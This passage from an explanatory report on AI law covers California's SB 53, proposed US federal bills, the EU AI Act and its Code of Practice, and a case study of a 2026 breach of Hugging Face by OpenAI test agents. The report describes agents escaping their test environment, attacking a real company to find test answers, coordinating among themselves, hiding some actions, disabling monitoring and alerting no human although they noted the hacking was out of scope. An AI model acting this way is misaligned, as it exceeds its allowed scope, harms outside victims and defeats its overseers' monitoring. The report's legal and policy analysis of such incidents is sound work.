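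Some existential threats might involve no sudden deaths. For example, people could hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take back control. That might permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but it would be hard to fit into a definition based on casualties and property damage.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These exclusions are understandable because a state has limited power over federal agencies, but they mean that the law barely addresses the risk of a government using AI to make its own rule permanent.

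For anyone worried about extinction, the weakest part of SB 53 is its treatment of near misses. These are about the best evidence regulators can get on extinction, since they can't study past cases as they do with car crashes. Most of the law's reporting duties apply only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model copied itself onto outside computers without such deception and its developer couldn't stop it, but nobody had been hurt yet, the developer might not have to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the escape demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

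### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight of AI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response.

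The division did not entirely follow party lines. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon was due to speak at the same AI conference as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the Senate a letter with dozens of other signatories, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026). They described the most advanced systems as "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asked for mandatory standards written by the government and for independent audits.

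Lawmakers proposed very different remedies. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, favored independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and was not sure that everyone in Congress had.

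Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

It is reasonable to be suspicious when executives warn about their own products. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so also advertises the power of its products. An executive who tells Congress that a model may be too powerful to control is also telling investors that it is very powerful. This is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong.

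### The White House Accord

On September 29, about two weeks after his "conspiracy" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The first deadlines were set on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

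A company that missed these deadlines would break a promise to the president, but the Accord imposes no legal penalty. If the company lied about its progress, it might violate SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. The three main federal proposals would add binding duties nationwide, but Congress has not passed any of them.

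### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

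In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three bills share the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in how much they leave to companies and private inspectors.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
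|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately |

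The MONITOR Act would make it illegal to release an advanced model without government approval, much like a new drug. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop an unacceptably dangerous model. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them.

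The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest on liability, making developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if an AI agent damages an airline's booking system while looking for a cheap flight for a customer, the airline could claim against the developer. In a negligence claim, the airline would also have to prove that the developer was careless. The FRONTIER Act relied more on fines. Its July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a violation lasting 30 days could have led to a $30 million fine.

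Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with AI that improves itself. It would allow CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to require human oversight of research and limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues believe CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The powers address the fear of losing control more directly than SB 53 does, because the government could act before anyone had died. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028.

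Passage that soon is unlikely. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. California may act first. On December 7 its lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 1047 also included a duty to be able to shut a model down.

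### The risk of political abuse

An official with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against a company the government dislikes. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, which is one reason to take this risk seriously.

In June 2026 the federal government used existing export control laws to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use, as Klonick recounts. Congress wrote those laws to govern what leaves the country, and it exempted most decisions under them from the usual rules on public notice and judicial review. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the laws already worked as a "kill switch" for frontier AI and raised serious due process problems.

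The June order may not have been retaliation, since Anthropic's models had unusually strong hacking abilities and OpenAI also delayed a model at the government's request. But outsiders cannot easily tell a genuine security decision from a political one when officials do not have to defend it at a public hearing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object more broadly to restricting access to advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they warn that it concentrates power in the few organizations that still have access, reduces competition and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by using AI to find and fix security flaws before criminals exploit them. A licensing system like MONITOR's could well concentrate power in this way, since OpenAI can afford a long approval process more easily than a university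 laboratory can.

This argument is more convincing if AI's effects spread slowly, as those of electricity did. People will then have time to build defenses, and concentrated power may be the greater danger. But if one model could cause irreversible harm within days of its release, resilience would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slower course, while supporters of blocking powers generally think the faster one is likely enough to prepare for.

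Klonick objects to kill switches themselves. In her view, fear of an all-powerful machine leads legislators toward them when they should be dealing with companies that cut corners. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability to third parties and security standards for internal testing. Legislators could support all of these measures without believing that AI might end humanity, though most would also help if that risk is real.

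Supporters of new powers reply that the government will intervene anyway, so it should act under a law written for the purpose. Rep. Lieu's office, promoting the separate AI Kill Switch Act, complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. A dedicated law could specify what evidence officials need, how long an order lasts and how a company can challenge it.

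The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have promised some protection of this kind. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "strong government oversight and due process", with emergency orders limited to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The outside verifiers in the other two bills might also help, because an official who wanted to block a model for political reasons would have to explain why independent experts had found it safe.

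Anthropic proposed a stronger safeguard in a draft bill that leaked in October. The government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). But the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after its experience that year, and also a commercial interest in making its models harder to block. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

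A compromise would let officials stop a release at once, but only for a few days unless a judge extended the order. A short delay does a company fairly little harm, whereas a release may be irreversible. This would work only if judges were willing to question the government's evidence, and they often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

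## One law for several risks: the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 deals with one kind of danger, while the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers several. It bans some uses of AI, attaches safety duties to others, and has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Most AI, such as spam filters, falls into none of these groups, and the Act creates few or no new duties for it.

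The Act's groups of rules roughly match the kinds of risk. Most of the bans concern tools that an authoritarian government would want. The safety duties deal largely with accidents and violations of people's rights, and the rules for general-purpose models deal largely with catastrophes. The GDPR remains the main law on data breaches.

### What the Act bans

The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Two concern AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Others include using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, reading emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or political opinions. The newest ban covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent,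 or child sexual abuse material.

The Act also bans governments and companies from social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behavior or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than the behavior deserves. A city that moved a family down its housing list because of unpaid library fines would probably violate this ban.

The remaining ban is on live facial recognition by police in public places. The statute, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

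- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime, from a list of offenses that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete the results if they are refused.

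The Act restricts live facial recognition by police more tightly than searches of recorded images. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament effectively banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Civil liberties groups argued that this would break the Act. Attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so no exception would cover live identification. But if the police compared photographs a few days later, the Act's ban would probably not apply. The Act classes searches of recorded images as "high-risk" instead, and its rules on them have not taken effect yet.

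### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is safety components in products that already need an outside safety check, such as the software in a surgical robot. The second is systems for certain listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and policing.

The maker of a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them, use suitable training data, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The maker of a hiring program, for example, would need to check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. For most of the listed uses, makers can certify their own compliance. Kaminski criticized the 2021 draft for allowing this.

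People who think a system breaks the rules can complain to an authority, and can sometimes demand an explanation of a decision about them, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The Act gives them no right to compensation.

The Act would also have added little to the Tesla case, even if the crash had happened in Europe. For cars and some other products, EU officials write AI requirements into the industry's own safety rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this approach to machinery such as factory robots.

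The Act does even less about data breaches. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, but the amended text barely changes the GDPR's rules on personal data, so OpenAI would still have to report a bug like the one in March 2023 to a data protection authority.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

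These duties are vague, so independent experts wrote a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) that spells them out. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Companies that sign must always examine four risks. The tests in the last column below are examples, since the Code lets each company choose its own tests as long as they are state of the art.

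| Specified risk | What it covers | A test a company might run |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Making attacks or accidents with these materials easier or worse | Do novices plan a dangerous experiment better with the model than without it? |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Does the model hide its actions from a monitor? |
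| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on power grids | Can the model break into a simulated company network unaided? |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Do people change their views more after talking to the model than after reading a leaflet? |

Unlike SB 53, the Code sets no minimum number of deaths, so a company has to consider loss of control even if it cannot say how anyone would die.

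The required steps are the same for all four risks. The company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, a company can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

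For cyber offence, a company might set its first risk tier at the ability to find known flaws in software and its second at the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. If its current model is in the first tier, the company must describe the safeguards it would need at the second and estimate when one of its models will reach that tier. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

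The obvious weakness is that the company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as under SB 53. Its estimate of a risk can be a single word, such as "moderate". But the Code gives outsiders more ways to check the company's decisions. Before release, a signatory must send a report justifying its decision to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After release, it must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Its security must at least be able to stop a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend.

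Authoritarian use is not one of the four risks. Early drafts included violations of fundamental rights, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category that companies need to address only if they find such a risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The drafters reasoned that a developer cannot know all the later uses of its model, so the businesses that build products on it should be responsible. This reasoning has some merit, but it also applies to manipulation, which stayed on the list. A developer could also test how well its model picks out a government's critics from their posts, much as Staab and colleagues tested models on Reddit comments. The Code does list privacy and the concentration of power among the examples signatories should consider when they look for further risks.

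### What the fines say about priorities

The Act sets maximum fines as a share of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. The table shows these maximums for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, with the GDPR's for comparison. Both laws also set fixed maximums, which are lower for a company of this size.

| Violation | Law | Share of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | AI Act | 7% | €700 million |
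| Gravest data protection violations | GDPR | 4% | €400 million |
| Breaking high-risk or general-purpose model duties | AI Act | 3% | €300 million |
| Failing to notify a data breach | GDPR | 2% | €200 million |
| Giving authorities misleading information | AI Act | 1% | €100 million |

The Commission's 2021 proposal set maximum fines of 6% of turnover for banned practices and 4% for most other violations. Negotiators raised the first to 7% and lowered the second to 3%, so they evidently wanted to treat banned practices as much worse than failing to meet a duty.

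The maximum fines in the table depend on the type of rule broken, not on how dangerous the violation is. A call center that used AI to read its employees' emotions could be fined up to 7%, while a developer that skipped its tests for help with biological weapons could be fined at most 3%, though lawmakers presumably did not consider the call center more dangerous. A company can obey a ban simply by not doing something, so a violation looks deliberate, but it can break a safety duty by leaving a file incomplete. The 3% maximum is still far above SB 53's $1 million.

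The highest maximum fine may also not apply where it matters most. Police forces have no turnover, and the Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies, so a government could break the ban on live facial recognition and face no fine.

Actual fines can be far below the maximum. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for OpenAI's failure to notify Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, of the ChatGPT breach was at least €10 million. The Garante fined OpenAI €320,000, about 3% of that amount.

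Daily penalties may matter more for some products. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office supervise systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the company refuses an inspection, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the refusal continues. For the company in the table, that is up to €10 billion ÷ 365 × 5%, or about €1.4 million a day.

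### What applies in December 2026

| Part of the Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
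| High-risk systems in products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. These were real obstacles, but governments had partly created them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU countries had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

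The delay matters less for accidents than for violations of rights, because the new Product Liability Directive covers injuries from defective software but not discrimination.

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company sells even one unit of a design before the rules start, it can keep selling that design without complying until the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities don't have to comply until August 2030. A police force that buys software next year for searching recorded footage could have well over two years before the Act's rules apply to it.

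The same amending law introduced the ban on sexual images, which took effect less than five months after the law was signed. Public anger probably helped. At its peak, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers can evidently act quickly when the victims are easy to identify and few people will defend the practice.

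Enforcement against general-purpose models has begun. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to the news service MLex (2026). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began, roughly one for each company (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

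Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much the office can do. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that it cannot restrict a model from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access. The Act's wording falls between these two accounts. The Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power is weaker than the blocking powers in the American bills because a developer willing to pay the fine could keep its model available for some time.

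### The exemption for national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armed forces and intelligence agencies, but not ordinary police work.

The Act bans police from using live facial recognition to list everyone at a protest. But it does not apply if a domestic intelligence service runs the same software on the same cameras purely for national security. It would apply again if the service shared the system with the police for ordinary investigations.

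Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights objected during the negotiations that a government could escape the bans by invoking national security, which would exempt much authoritarian use from the law. The objection is strong because repressive governments routinely describe their opponents as security threats, as China did in Xinjiang.

The exemption can also keep cases from being counted. Gomez and colleagues ran ten AI incidents through a procedure for deciding which ones need an international response. Because the procedure follows the exclusions in existing laws, it ruled out an incident involving the military's use of AI to choose targets before anyone assessed the harm.

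The official reason for the exemption is that the EU has only the powers its members gave it by treaty. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each country. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the Act's bans rest on two other treaty powers. The EU's power over data protection supports the limits on police use of facial recognition, biometric categorization and crime prediction, and its power over the single market supports the rest. (Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs that partly exempt them from the police rules.)

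The treaty is only part of the reason the exemption is so broad. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied to phone and internet companies when a British law made them hand customer data to the intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. By the same reasoning, the EU could perhaps have regulated companies that sell surveillance software to intelligence agencies. The Commission's 2021 proposal had excluded only military systems. National governments, which had an obvious interest in keeping their own agencies exempt, pressed for the wider exemption.

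Intelligence agencies in Europe still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from EU law and has its own court in Strasbourg. In 2021, almost eight years after campaigners brought the case, that court ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy.

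## One event in several categories: the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. They did this to look for the answers to the test, and no person had told them to.

Most of the break-in took place over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described more than 17,000 recorded events and an AI attacker of unknown origin. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day the staff connected them to Hugging Face. Until then, about nine days after the break-in began,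 nobody had established whose agents they were. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

The scale of the breach became clear in late August, when OpenAI published its investigation alongside a separate one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents often noted in their written reasoning that hacking a real company was outside their assignment, but none alerted a human.

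### Three labels for the same facts

The breach was an accident because no person intended the harm. As in the Uber crash, though, people had deliberately turned off some protections. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public versions. It also wasn't running the software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

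The incident was also a data breach, because the agents obtained private data and passwords. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) uses that label in its full title. But data breach laws mostly impose duties on the organization that held the data. Hugging Face had to work out whether it had exposed anyone's information and whom to warn. Rules like the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach do much less to regulate the company whose software broke in.

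The cause was a loss of control, at least in the looser sense, because the agents did things OpenAI had not intended and stopping them took more than a week. It did not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because OpenAI ended the test runs after the alert and later locked the main model away. Nobody died, and nothing suggests damage near the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. The event entered the debate on existential threat because researchers had warned for years about systems that pursue a goal past the limits people set, and these agents had done so outside a laboratory.

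Authoritarian use is the only one of the four kinds of risk that does not apply.

| Label | Deciding fact | Main legal consequence | Who is likely to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No person intended the harm | Negligence claims are possible, but criminal charges are difficult | Hugging Face and other victims |
| Data breach | Agents obtained private data | Duties to notify, mostly for Hugging Face | Privacy regulators, people whose data was exposed |
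| Loss of control | Agents acted outside OpenAI's instructions | Reports under AI safety laws, if the event fits their definitions | AI regulators, legislators |

### Can a company commit a computer crime by accident?

If a person had done what the agents did, it would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The legal news site Above the Law complained that talk of an existential threat had "sucked up all the media attention" and left this plainer question aside.

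The Act is hard to apply here because its main offenses require intentional access to a computer or intentional damage, and no court has decided how to measure intent when software picks its own target. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest using a clause about people who intentionally access a computer without permission and recklessly cause damage. They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks.

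It may well have been reckless, which is enough for the clause's damage requirement. But the clause also requires the access to be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's computers.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have a similar weakness, because both defendants sent out their software deliberately, even though they didn't intend the damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. Morris had meant the program to enter those computers but not to damage them. In a 2021 case, a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that the company had sent on purpose and that had unexpectedly caused damage.

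A prosecutor would have a stronger case with evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. If emails showed that managers expected the agents to attack outside companies and let the tests continue, a jury might infer intent. Knowledge that agents had reached the internet is much weaker evidence of intent.

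A ruling two weeks after OpenAI's announcement made the question harder. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's website for its customers. On August 4 the federal appeals court for the western states held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). OpenAI was running the test itself, so it had no customer to point to. But nobody had asked its agents to go to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked for help on Amazon. The court also urged caution about stretching an anti-hacking statute to new technology, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

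In June, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. The order doesn't change what counts as illegal.

Hugging Face could also bring a civil claim under the Act for its losses. It would have the same trouble proving intent, and the Act rules out civil claims over negligently designed software. British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offense in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorized access, which seems to be missing here. The firm asks whether carelessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offense in itself.

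### The negligence claim

Negligence fits better because it does not depend on intent. The legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most lawsuits over such agents to allege negligence, and a claimant would have to show that the harm was foreseeable.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, cites the May 2026 paper that introduced the hacking test, which some OpenAI employees co-wrote. An earlier OpenAI model had captured 210 "flags", the tokens that prove a successful hack, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. This shows a tendency to stray from the assigned task, although using another flaw inside a test is much milder than attacking a real company. The sightings in late May are stronger evidence.

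Accounts differ on what OpenAI noticed in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a lawsuit filed in November, alleges that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In August, OpenAI attributed the discovery to its own alert. The difference would matter to a court assessing how careful the company was, but even in OpenAI's version, the alert came about a week after the break-in.

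Proving the cause may be easier than it looks. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. OpenAI has also published a detailed account of what its agents did.

The larger obstacle is the type of loss. According to an article in Lawfare, developers have a general duty to avoid harming the people or property of anyone they foreseeably endanger, but their duties for other kinds of injury are narrower. Hugging Face's known costs were mostly for staff time, outside experts and new passwords, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The company also had to rebuild some of its machines, so it could argue that the agents had damaged its property, but the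 damages for that might be modest.

A lawsuit also needs a willing claimant. In the first announcement, OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said his company was "grateful for the collaboration". OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security models. A smaller victim with no business reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI might be less forgiving. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the strict liability that covers unusually dangerous activities, so that such a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

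### The states step in

State attorneys general have been much more eager to act. In August, fifteen of them, all Republicans, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show it would run them responsibly. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, also asked for whistleblower protections. Alabama then issued a subpoena. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, also served one, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

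California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued on November 16. He relied on two general laws that long predate AI. They forbid unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a community. California cities and counties once used nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes.

Nuisance law suits this case because the state does not need Hugging Face's cooperation and can ask a judge to order changes before anything worse happens. But Bonta has to show a danger to the public, and an attack on one private company may not be enough. This is presumably why the complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than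 80 times in testing. OpenAI had also warned dozens of other organizations that agents had entered their systems, and some agents had reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of the 80 episodes as one violation, the fines would come to about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The fines could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every user the company had misled. The court-ordered changes and the demand that OpenAI give up profits from the practices probably matter more.

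OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Incidents at two other labs give this reply some support. OpenAI's announcement prompted a review in which Anthropic discovered that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests, and two of the three had not noticed. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts Google's disclosure that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May. These incidents may help OpenAI argue that its practices were normal for the industry, but they also make the next accident easier to foresee.

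### Why OpenAI may not have had to report it

OpenAI announced the breach two days after its own alert, though American AI law arguably did not require it to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident in identical words. Since the breach injured nobody, only the three-part category for models that deceive their developers could apply.

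The first part is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The August investigations found that agents had disguised their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The second part is that the event must fall outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and it probably did, too, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill.

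The third part, that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in did limited damage, and almost any improvement in AI arguably raises the risk a little. But OpenAI has since called the event a "warning shot" and written that its models are approaching a level that could allow "real loss of control". That would make it awkward for the company to argue that the risk had not materially increased, so the case for a duty to report is stronger now than it was in July.

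The practical effect would still have been small, because California requires little more than the date and a short description, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more. The sightings in May better illustrate what the laws miss. Agents had reached the internet against instructions but had not yet hurt anyone, and a report then might have led someone to ask whether the tests should continue.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are likely to change the public's understanding of a risk, including events involving unreleased models. To limit the burden, they would allow slower or periodic reports for all but the worst incidents. They also worry that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most get the most scrutiny. In California's lawsuit, for example, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled its monitoring, and he would have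 had less evidence against a company that had published nothing.

### Europe's exemption for research

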